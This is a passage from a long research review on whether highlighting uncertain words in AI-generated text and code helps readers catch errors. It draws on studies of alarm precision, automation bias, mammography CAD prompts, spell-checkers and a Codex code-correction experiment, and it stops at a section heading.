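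There is also theoretical reason to doubt that one break-even accuracy fits every task. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models the combined performance of a person and an aid from how well each can tell signals from noise and how much the person trusts the aid. The largest possible gain comes when the two are about equally good. A much weaker aid can make people perform worse than they would alone, but only if they trust it too much. If they trust it too little, they perform about as well as they would without it. In this model, the break-even accuracy depends on the user's skill and trust, so a highlighter that helps a novice programmer could hurt an expert who trusts it too much.

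### Applying the figure to highlights

The 70% figure refers to overall accuracy, which includes correctly giving no warning, so it can't be compared with a highlighter's precision. A precision of 22%, or even 51%, is therefore not evidence that the highlights fall below the threshold and are harmful. In the 1,000-word example, the software correctly highlighted 14 words and correctly left 931 unmarked, for an overall accuracy of 94.5%. That is far above 70%, but software that highlighted nothing would be right about 980 words and score 98%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for highlighting because most words are correct, and each one left unmarked counts as a success.

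Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the conflict-prediction tool. Its accuracy was above their confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the tool had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none of those pairs.

They also found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and benefit (the correlation was 0.18). Some of the comparisons they collected show why low precision need not be harmful. A positive effect size in this table means the aid helped, and 0.8 counts as large.

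| Task | Overall accuracy | Precision | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick and gauge, many false alarms | 60% | 56% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
| Driving | 71% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Baggage screening by volunteers | 78% | 47% | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| Artificial visual search | 75% | 23% | 1.0 and 1.8 |

In St. John and Manes's (2002) visual search study, more than three out of four cues were false alarms, yet students searched much better with the cues than without them. The joystick students had a more precise aid but did much worse.

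One likely reason is that the joystick students had a second task. Rein and colleagues list 34 comparisons, 19 of them from experiments in which people had only one task. The aid improved performance in all 19, and every negative effect came from an experiment with several tasks at once. This is encouraging for highlights, because someone checking an AI-written report usually has one task. The support is limited, though, because none of the 19 comparisons involved text or an aid with an overall accuracy below 67%.

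A second reason is that people can verify some warnings much more easily than others. Manzey and colleagues (2014) simulated the control room of a chemical plant and varied the precision of the alarms from 10 to 90%. When participants could not check whether an alarm was real, they ignored many alarms from the less precise systems. When they could open the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even after the researchers made checking more laborious. When the researchers gave them a more demanding second task, they started ignoring alarms again.

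Highlights resemble the alarms that people can check, but the time a check takes varies widely. A programmer can dismiss a false alarm on the variable name "total" in a second or two, but a reader may need an encyclopedia to dismiss one on a date. If each of the 63 highlights in the example took two seconds to check, the reader would spend about two minutes to find 14 errors. At 30 seconds each, it would take over half an hour. The same precision could therefore be acceptable in code and intolerable in a historical essay, where readers might reasonably stop checking the highlights.

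*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) comes closer to comparing highlighted and plain output. People looked for faults with an AI system that was right 70% of the time. In one condition they saw only its judgment, and in the other they also saw an explanation that worked as a direct visual cue. Across all trials, people were faster and more accurate with the explanation. The researchers found this surprising for such an unreliable system and report that neither misses nor false alarms seriously harmed performance. They caution that visual cues with clear benefits usually bring a high risk of overreliance.

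### Two-state and graded warnings

Most of these aids either gave an alert or stayed silent. A *graded* warning also shows how likely a problem is. Highlights can use one colour for every word above the threshold or, as in Villavicencio and colleagues' interface, darker colours for higher scores.

In principle, grading should help people choose which warnings to act on. They could check the dark highlights first and ignore the pale ones when short of time. Two sets of experiments support this. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared an alarm with two states, "ok" and "too high", with one that added "potentially too high", and found that the graded version improved performance. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used a decision aid for ice forming on the aircraft in flight. Some pilots saw a graph of the system's current confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Pilots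 with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice, but many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite other experiments, by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots with help from an aid. The aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, and none of these formats improved people's use of it. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on the same problem, also covers verbal descriptors and reports that people used the aid very inefficiently with every format.

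Tatasciore and colleagues then ran a larger test with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and factors such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the participants, the aid also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them these labels meant the advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and it was right at those rates.

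The researchers also varied *transparency*, the amount of information about how the aid reached its recommendation. In one block of 100 missions, the display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each factor. In the other, it showed the aid's calculated score for each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account, so a participant could see that it had left out the rain.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision | Workload (1–10) |
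|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Confidence labels | 89% | 72% | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Low transparency | 86% | 72% | 11.7 | 4.5 |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 4.2 |

The confidence labels had no overall effect on any measure. High transparency made people faster and slightly lowered their workload. It also raised accuracy from about 82% to 86% of missions (calculated from the table), entirely because people accepted right advice more often. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

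Participants used the labels. When the aid was somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of the correct advice (87% instead of 91%), took 12.0 seconds instead of 10.3, and rated their workload at 4.5 instead of 4.2. Each label appeared on half the missions, and the researchers conclude that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

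They attribute the conflict with McGuirl and Sarter to how often each aid was right when its confidence was low. The pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time in those cases, so automatically rejecting its advice was a good strategy. The students' aid was still right 60% of the time. A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 75 of 100 missions, compared with 65 for one who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation. The students needed to examine the doubtful cases, and the labels did not show which of those recommendations were wrong.

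Tatasciore and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the benefits that Wiczorek and Manzey found. Participants in those experiments had a second task and probably less time to check, so a signal of how seriously to take each alarm was more useful to them. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and could verify the advice themselves. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary the number of tasks.

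Readers of highlighted text are usually in a situation more like the students' than the pilots'. At 22% precision, 78% of highlighted words are correct, so a reader who changed them all would do more harm than good. Even at 51%, automatic changes would damage almost as many passages as they could repair. A highlight is therefore useful only as a prompt to check, and developers could encourage checking, for example by placing the relevant source beside each highlight.

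However, half of the students' missions carried the lower-confidence label, while highlights may cover only a few per cent of a text. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that rarer low-confidence labels might change the overall balance. If people become more accepting of everything without a warning, the unmarked words could matter more than the highlighted ones because there are far more of them.

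### General warnings

Chat interfaces often display a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every sentence, so it may make readers more sceptical, but it cannot help them decide whether to check, for example, a tunnel's length or its opening date.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested general warnings in three experiments on a fictitious medical task. Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether there were more dark or light cells. They judged 60 images with recommendations from a simulated AI, which made systematic errors in one direction, and then 25 images alone. The last 25 images showed whether participants kept making the AI's mistakes without its recommendations.

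In the first experiment, each of 175 students was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The two descriptions contain the same information, but the one that emphasised errors did more to keep students from accepting wrong recommendations and acquiring bias. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a general message about possible AI errors and biases also reduced the acquisition of bias.

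The third experiment added a group that worked without any AI. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those who worked alone. This is a demanding comparison for the AI, because Vicente and Matute had earlier found that people perform this task well unaided. Still, the AI's errors affected participants even though they could see the evidence and had been warned.

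Studies disagree somewhat about the effect of wording. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which giving people any information about the AI's performance lowered trust and acceptance compared with giving none, whether the researchers described it as 20% errors or 80% accuracy. Lower acceptance helps only when the advice is wrong, and a general warning could also lead people to reject correct answers, much as the students became more likely to reject right advice labelled "somewhat confident".

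These results matter for testing highlights because a highlighted interface usually explains that shaded passages may be wrong, which is itself a general warning. If the group with plain output gets no such warning, any improvement could come from the warning instead of the location of the highlights. A fair trial would give both groups the same general warning about errors and add highlights for only one.

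### Marks that persuade regardless of their merit

A highlight could also change a reader's opinion of a passage without leading them to check it. Du, Liu and Xian (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, although their experiment was about suspected AI authorship, not errors in AI output.

The researchers wrote a course paper of middling quality about online education and showed it to 214 university teachers in an online experiment. Each teacher also saw a report from a fictitious detection system, "AcademicCheck", that put the AI-written share at either 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers also saw four sentences in red, which the report presented as needing manual review. The researchers had written these sentences to be formulaic but free of obvious factual or logical errors. No detector had analysed the paper, so neither the percentages nor the red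 marks were evidence of who wrote it.

When teachers saw the 87% figure, they thought it more likely that AI had written the paper and gave it lower marks for overall quality, originality, language and logical structure. The red highlighting affected their ratings of the language and made them more inclined to intervene, for instance by requesting revisions or an explanation of the writing process. The effect of the highlighting depended on the detection rate for several measures, including the percentage mark, originality and logical structure, but not for the overall rating from 1 to 10. Du and colleagues suggest that the percentage created a general suspicion and the red sentences appeared to support it.

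The experiment used a single paper. The red colour and the wording always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The teachers reported what they would do rather than grading real students. Only 16 of them had used a detection or plagiarism tool for AI text before, and experienced users might react differently.

The teachers also could not check who had written a sentence, whereas a reader can look up whether a tunnel opened in 1984. Being able to check does not entirely remove the persuasive effect. The students in the joystick experiment could read the gauge themselves and knew that their aid gave false alarms, but they still reported a failure after 35% of those false alarms.

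## What happens to errors that are not highlighted

Highlights can also change how people read unhighlighted text. Suppose the software shades "50 kilometres" in the sentence about the Channel Tunnel but leaves the wrong date, "1984", unshaded. The reader looks up the length, finds that it is right and goes on to the next sentence. They may have missed the wrong date because checking the length used time and attention they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the sentence, or because they assumed the software had found nothing wrong with the date. The second explanation is reliance in the sense used in the alarm studies.

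These two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is attention, letting people read the text once before the highlights appear should help. If the problem is that people assume unmarked text is correct, they need to know how many errors the software leaves unmarked. Unmarked errors may also be hard to spot. Detectors tend to miss mistakes that the model makes confidently, and some of these may look familiar to the reader too, such as a false date that many websites repeat.

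### Complacency and automation bias

Human factors researchers use two terms for people's failure to catch a machine's errors. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. *Automation bias* means using a decision aid as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. This bias can lead to errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when a reader overlooks "1984" because it is unshaded. It can also lead to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, as when a reader replaces "50 kilometres" with a wrong figure because the original is shaded.

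Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems appeared in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them. Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that the two overlap, because in both cases people give too little attention to the underlying information. If they are right, telling readers that the software misses some errors will not reliably prevent either problem.

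In a later paper, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated two ways an aid can fail for the first time after a run of correct performance. It can give wrong advice, which they link to automation bias, or no advice, which they link to complacency. For highlights, a false alarm corresponds to wrong advice and a miss to no advice, so evidence that people resist one kind of failure doesn't show that they resist the other.

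The condition about several tasks also looks too narrow. In the studies of mammograms and heart sounds below, people had only one task, and faulty computer output still appeared to harm their performance.

Calling a reader complacent also assumes some standard for how much checking is enough. In the earlier 1,000-word example, only six of the 937 unmarked words were wrong. At that error rate, checking only the highlights may be a sensible use of time for a casual email, but it would be negligent for a drug prescription. A lower detection rate for unmarked errors is a drawback of highlighting whether or not the reader is at fault.

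### Cues that point to targets

Experiments with military displays provide evidence on the attention explanation. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them military, stood in a virtual-reality room and searched images of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a frame once the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

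The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the unexpected device, despite the instruction. Participants found unexpected targets more often when the frame appeared over the target in the terrain than when it stayed in one place on the screen. This gives some reason to mark doubtful words in the text itself instead of listing them in a side panel, although a page of text is a very different display.

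In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), sixteen military personnel piloted an uncrewed aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. Some targets were cued, and the cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped with expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, and both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) also reports that people found unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable.

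A more precise highlighter could therefore make unmarked errors easier to overlook, because readers would have better reason to look only at the marked text. This drawback has to be weighed against the benefits of fewer false alarms. The comparison with text has limits. Both experiments had only 16 participants, who searched wide scenes, while a reader can go back over a page. The nuclear device was also a different kind of target from the others. Its closest equivalent in a document may be a type of error that the software never marks, such as a condition the model left out of a summary, which leaves no word to highlight.

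### Prompts on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for breast screening closely resembles uncertainty highlighting. It places marks, which radiologists call prompts, on areas of a breast X-ray that may contain signs of cancer. A specialist then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what happens when detection software misses a cancer. They followed up a British trial in which 50 specialists read 180 cases with and without prompts from the R2 ImageChecker software. Earlier evaluations had found that the software prompted about 90% of cancers but also produced about two prompts per case. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software missed, too few for the researchers' purposes.

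The researchers therefore chose 60 new cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many of the software's failures. The software had correctly prompted only 10 of the 30 cancers. On the other 20, it had placed no prompt or marked only the wrong areas. Twenty specialists from the trial read the new cases with the software's output. They did not know that the software missed two-thirds of these cancers, compared with roughly a third in the trial, and the researchers tried to hide the change by keeping other features of the cases similar.

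On average, the specialists recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were just difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other specialists without any computer output. This group recalled significantly more cancers. The difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had failed to prompt correctly, as we would expect under either explanation.

The specialists had been told to look at the films as usual before looking at the software's output. If they did, the prompts could not have directed their first look, which is some evidence that attention is not the whole explanation. Some may have read the films less carefully because they expected help, or dropped their own suspicions when they found no prompt.

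Alberdi and colleagues could not assign specialists to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. If this difference had any effect, it should have favoured the group with prompts, so it is unlikely to explain their poorer results. But the readers had also formed their expectations on a better-performing tool before the study, and the set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

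The effect may also depend on skill. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the original trial. Among the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases, prompts raised detection of the easier cancers by about 1.6 percentage points. Among the six best readers, prompts lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by about 14.5 points. Six readers is a small sample, but the result suggests that highlighting can harm experts more than it helps them, because they would have found many of the marked errors anyway.

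### Prompts in routine screening

Large studies of everyday practice show how much these effects matter outside the laboratory. The best known, published by Fenton, Taplin and colleagues in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American sites between 1998 and 2002, according to NEJM Clinician. Seven of the sites started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time.

At those sites, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2%, or about 30 more false positives per 1,000 women without cancer. The share of positive results that were cancer fell from 4.1 to 3.2%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* adds that sensitivity, the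 share of cancers found, rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant and came mainly from carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue.

The number of false prompts helps explain the extra recalls. The study recorded about five or six women with cancer for every 1,000 mammograms. At two prompts per case, radiologists would see about 2,000 prompts for every five or six cancers, so well under 1% of prompts would mark a cancer.

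A later analysis, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres from 1998 to 2006. It found much smaller harm, with specificity falling from 91.9 to 91.4%, recalls rising from 8.4 to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss prompts more readily, or the software may have improved.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it between 2003 and 2009. Accuracy was no better with CAD. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways found 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This is what we would expect if CAD's prompts made radiologists less watchful in the areas it didn't mark, but the researchers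 didn't randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without CAD.

Some studies were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports Gromet's finding that a single radiologist caught more cancers with CAD than without, with only a small rise in recalls. In Britain, where two specialists normally read each mammogram, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared two readers with one reader using CAD. Both arrangements found nearly the same share of cancers. The trial was useful for staffing decisions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prompts because no group had a single reader working without them.

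None of these field results measures how often radiologists found the cancers that the software missed. An unchanged overall detection rate could mean that prompts had no effect, or that gains on prompted cancers offset losses on unprompted ones. Prompts cannot help much with cancers that a radiologist sees but judges harmless. Similarly, readers may not correct a highlighted false claim that they already believe.

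Newer systems have had better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women received either standard screening by two radiologists or screening supported by AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which sent the highest-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with nearly the same rate of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The trial is strong evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't measure the effect of the marks alone, because the AI system also determined how many radiologists read each examination, and they knew which cases it had rated high-risk. A text interface that only shades words provides much less help than this system did.

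### The spell-checker

The spelling and grammar checker in a word processor is a highlighter that most people have used. In *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, Dennis Galletta and colleagues (2005) asked students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word with the checker either on or off. The checker underlined some of the letter's errors, missed others and flagged some correct text. In one passage it flagged the verb after the surname "Bales", which it treated as a plural, but missed "rolls" written for "roles".

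The researchers also divided the students by their scores on a test of verbal ability. In early results from a small group, high scorers left about 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while lower scorers left about 12 and 17. Most of the high scorers' advantage disappeared when they used the checker, much as prompts hurt the best mammogram readers most.

This task is closer to reading AI output than searching for tanks is, because people had to find errors in ordinary prose. But a spelling checker is usually right about misspelled words, and the students may have learned to trust it over years of use. People might trust an uncertainty highlighter less if it raised many false alarms. The letter also contained unusually many places where the checker would be wrong, so the effect could be smaller in everyday writing.

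### Whether people notice that the software has got worse

Readers could protect themselves by checking unmarked text more carefully when the software misses more errors, but they would have to notice the change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system starts to fail.

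Forty-eight practising physicians and final-year medical students listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten. In the last ten cases, the visual display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of malfunction.

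Half of the participants saw the recommendation first. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw it, and could then change their answer. Researchers call the second procedure *cognitive forcing*, and it resembles showing highlights only after a first reading.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

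The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants made a mistake only when they agreed with it. They accepted 42% of its wrong recommendations. Cognitive forcing did not help, since participants who answered first accepted 48% of the wrong recommendations in that block, compared with 35% for the other group.

These results are hard to explain by inattention alone. Participants who answered first had already listened to each sound, and their first answers did not become less accurate over the experiment. In the last three blocks, they would have done better to ignore the AI. However, their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

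The decline was unusually fast, and the mismatched display makes the last block hard to interpret. More than a third of the participants were still students. The AI also gave a recommendation in every case, which the physicians could compare with what they heard. A highlighter shows nothing when it misses an error, so a reader who also overlooks the error gets no sign of the miss. This could make a decline in recall even harder to notice. Developers can change the software's recall unintentionally, for instance when they replace the model that writes the text but keep the same detector.

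### When the losses outweigh the gains

A simple calculation shows when highlights reduce the total number of errors that people leave. Suppose readers of plain output catch 50% of errors. With highlights, they catch 80% of the marked errors, but only 35% of the unmarked ones because they look less carefully at the rest. These figures are invented for illustration. If the software's recall is r, the share of all errors that readers catch is

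0.80r + 0.35(1 − r) = 0.35 + 0.45r

Readers with highlights would catch more than half of the errors only when recall (r), the share of errors that are highlighted, is above one third. In a text with 20 errors, readers of plain output would catch ten. Readers with highlights would catch about 14 if recall were 80%, between 11 and 12 if it were 50%, and about nine if it were 20%, which is fewer than with no highlights.

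Several of the detectors described earlier have a recall near that break-even point. In the comparison based on data from Zhang and colleagues, recall was about 29% for stated confidence, 35% for token entropy and 55% for the SpanUQ probe. With the invented reading figures, readers would catch 48%, 51% and 60% of errors respectively, compared with 50% on plain output, so only the probe would make a noticeable difference.

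For other figures, the break-even recall is (p − u) / (m − u), where p is the share of errors caught on plain output, and m and u are the shares of marked and unmarked errors caught with highlights. When p is 50%, the break-even recall changes considerably with m and u.

| Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Break-even recall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 14% |
| 80% | 35% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
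| 60% | 35% | 60% |

Even a weak detector helps if readers check unmarked text almost as carefully as they would without highlights. But the detector must find most of the errors to be worth using if readers often dismiss correct highlights, as in the last row. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out the time readers spend on false alarms and the correct passages they wrongly change. If the unmarked errors are more harmful than the marked ones, the break-even point is higher.

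### What a study has to report

To test whether highlighting changes how often people catch unmarked errors, researchers must report the catch rates for marked and unmarked errors separately. They also need both rates for the group that sees plain output. To get these, they can run the detector on the same text without showing the results, then sort the errors into those it would have marked and those it would have missed.

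The gap between detection rates for marked and unmarked errors can mislead without figures for readers of plain output. Suppose readers with highlights catch 80% of marked errors and 35% of unmarked ones. The highlights may have drawn attention away from unmarked text, or the unmarked errors may be harder to spot. If readers of plain output catch 70% of the errors the software would have marked and only 30% of the rest, the highlights did not make readers miss more unmarked errors. Alberdi and colleagues ran their second study to rule out explanations based on difficulty.

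A stronger design would hide some of the software's correct highlights at random, so that the same error is marked for some readers and unmarked for others. Researchers could also compare how often readers miss unmarked errors beside a highlight and in paragraphs without any. If readers mostly miss the errors beside highlights, the likely cause is that highlights draw attention away from nearby text. If they miss errors equally often in paragraphs without highlights, they are probably treating unmarked text as checked.

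Studies of unmarked errors need more data than a comparison of overall accuracy. Each group needs about 170 chances to catch an unmarked error for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. If a text contains six unmarked errors, that means at least 28 readers per group, and more in practice because one person's successes and failures are not independent. An experiment with a dozen people per group could easily show that highlights help readers catch marked errors but miss a decline in how many unmarked errors they catch.

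## Correcting AI-written code with doubtful tokens highlighted

Programmers can run the code they are checking, but a failed run often doesn't show which line to change. Highlighting doubtful tokens could shorten the search. OpenAI's online playground could already colour tokens by generation probability when Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) set out to measure whether such highlights help, in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They knew of no earlier study that had measured this.

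The researchers recruited 30 employees of a large American technology company, all with some experience of the programming language Python. Half had used it for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI tool that completes code. Each participant did three short exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. For each exercise, everyone received the same faulty solution, which Codex, an OpenAI model, had written in June 2022.

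Each participant corrected one solution as plain output, one with highlights on tokens of low generation probability, and one with highlights from what the researchers called an *edit model*. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and which exercise came with which highlights. Participants had ten minutes per exercise and could at any time run their code or a set of unit tests, which check that the code gives the right result for particular inputs.

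### The two kinds of highlight

The edit model estimated how likely a programmer was to change each token. To build it, the researchers asked nine other programmers, six per exercise, to correct the same Codex solutions. They counted a token as edited if a programmer changed, deleted or commented out at least one character of it. A token's score was the share of the six who had edited it, and the software highlighted any token that at least four had edited.

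This rule highlighted 203 characters across the three exercises. To make the comparison fair, the researchers then set the threshold for generation probability at 0.694, so that highlighting every token below it covered about as many characters (205).

The Base 7 exercise shows how differently the two methods highlighted tokens. The program has to convert a number to base 7, so that 100 becomes 202 (two 49s, no sevens and two ones). Codex's program put an extra "0" in the result. The edit model highlighted only that "0". The highlights based on generation probability fell on correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", where the model could have continued in several ways.

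Deleting the "0" was enough to pass all the unit tests, but the code still failed in a special case that the tests did not cover. Neither method could highlight that error, because it came from missing code, which had no tokens to mark.

In the Most Common Word exercise, the edit model highlighted exactly the two tokens that needed changing. Highlighting based on generation probability marked one of them, along with a comment and some correct code. In the third exercise, Ugly Number, Codex had written something close to Ruby, a different programming language. The edit model highlighted most of the code that had to be removed, while the probability-based highlighting missed several obvious errors.

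Most of the edit model's 203 highlighted characters were therefore in Ugly Number, and the other two exercises had only one or two highlights each. Generation probability spread its highlights over all three. Although the total amount highlighted was equal, the edit model had far fewer highlights in two exercises, which may account for part of its advantage.

### Results

The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the kind of highlighting had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05.

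| | Plain output | Generation probability | Edit model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Stopped by the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% | – |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 | 0.009 |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Highlighted tokens edited | – | 26% | 65% | – |
| Same tokens edited in plain output | – | 23% | 47% | – |
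| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 | <0.001 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 0.068 |

Highlights based on generation probability gave no benefit over plain output on any measure where the two could be compared. The edit model's highlights did best on every measure, but the evidence that they beat plain output is weaker than the table suggests. Programmers were significantly faster with them than with the other highlights (p = 0.003), but their advantage of about 40 seconds over plain output was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The only clear gain over plain output was that programmers typed less new code (p = 0.010).

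The two rows on edited tokens separate the effect of the highlight from the effect of the error itself. Without highlights, programmers changed 47% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, because many of those tokens were visibly wrong. Highlighting them raised the figure to 65%. For tokens of low generation probability, highlighting raised it only from 23% to 26%. The programmers evidently checked those highlights and found nothing to fix, or stopped looking at them; one said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

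The data also partly address the worry about unmarked text. With the edit model, programmers changed 13% of unhighlighted tokens, compared with 21% of all tokens in plain output, a significant difference. But the 21% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. Without them, the figure is about 13% (a rough calculation from the published averages), so programmers seem to have edited the rest of the code as much as they would have without highlights. Because the edit model had marked most of the errors, this shows little about how often people would catch an error outside the highlights.

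### The ten-minute limit and the small sample

Seven out of ten attempts on plain output hit the time limit, and the researchers recorded each as ten minutes. The averages therefore understate how long the work would have taken. Based on the figures in the table, people who finished in time took about 7.6 minutes with plain output and 7.5 with the edit model, so almost all of the time saved came from more people finishing.

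The share of unit tests passed was also largely a measure of who finished. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished within ten minutes passed every test, whichever highlights they had. Vasconcelos and colleagues think a longer limit would have widened the gap in time between the edit-model and generation-probability highlights. It might also have narrowed the gap in tests passed, if slower participants had eventually found the errors without help.

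Workload followed the same pattern. People who finished early rated their workload at 35.6 on average, and people who ran out of time rated it at 53.4. If highlights had affected workload only by changing how many people finished, the expected averages would be about 48, 48 and 43, close to the measured 49.5, 46.4 and 43.5. There is no sign here that the highlights themselves added to workload. The section on cognitive load considers whether a study of this size could have detected such an effect.

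The sample was small for the other outcomes too, with only eight to twelve people seeing each exercise in each version. If each attempt either passed or failed, researchers would need roughly 280 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 38% to 50%, and this study had 30. Repeated measurements on the same people reduce that number somewhat, but a p-value of 0.145 is still compatible with a useful gain in accuracy, or with none. Experience mattered more than highlighting. Participants with less than a year of Python passed 8% of the tests on average, compared with 52% for those with more than five years.

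Some details hint at overreliance, though they come from only a handful of people. On Ugly Number, participants who submitted in time passed 100% of the tests with plain output, 50% with edit-model highlights and 33% with generation-probability highlights. On Base 7, three of the nine people with edit-model highlights submitted code that passed the tests but failed the special case, compared with two of the eleven with plain output. The three with highlights submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, and the two with plain output after 7.5 minutes. Several participants said in interviews that they took the absence of highlights as a sign that the code was right.

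### Why the edit model is close to an answer key

The edit model was trained on corrections that other people had made to the same solutions the participants would correct. In real programming, no one has yet corrected a new suggestion, so there are no such edits to learn from. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their version a best case, built to test whether good highlights would help at all before anyone invested in a general system.

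Such a system could learn from coding assistants' records of how users edit the suggested code. It would have to predict edits in new code, and it might lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, as Gros and Devanbu's probe did. Edits are also an imperfect guide to errors. Programmers rename variables for reasons of taste, and a mistake that nobody notices leads to no edit, so the model would leave unmarked the mistakes people most need help with.

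The result is therefore closer to an upper bound on how much simple highlights can help with such tasks than to a forecast of how a product would perform. Even so, participants passed only half of the unit tests with the highlights. The time limit is part of the reason, but the interviews suggest that another is that highlights show where to look but not what to do there. One participant did not know whether to delete the marked code or add to it, or whether the whole line was wrong or only the word.

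The experiment also did not measure how much time highlights add in the common situation where the code is already correct, because all three solutions contained errors. In its design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, Microsoft presents the edit-model highlights as an example of showing users how well a system works. It also says that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with their own users.

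### What programmers want from highlights

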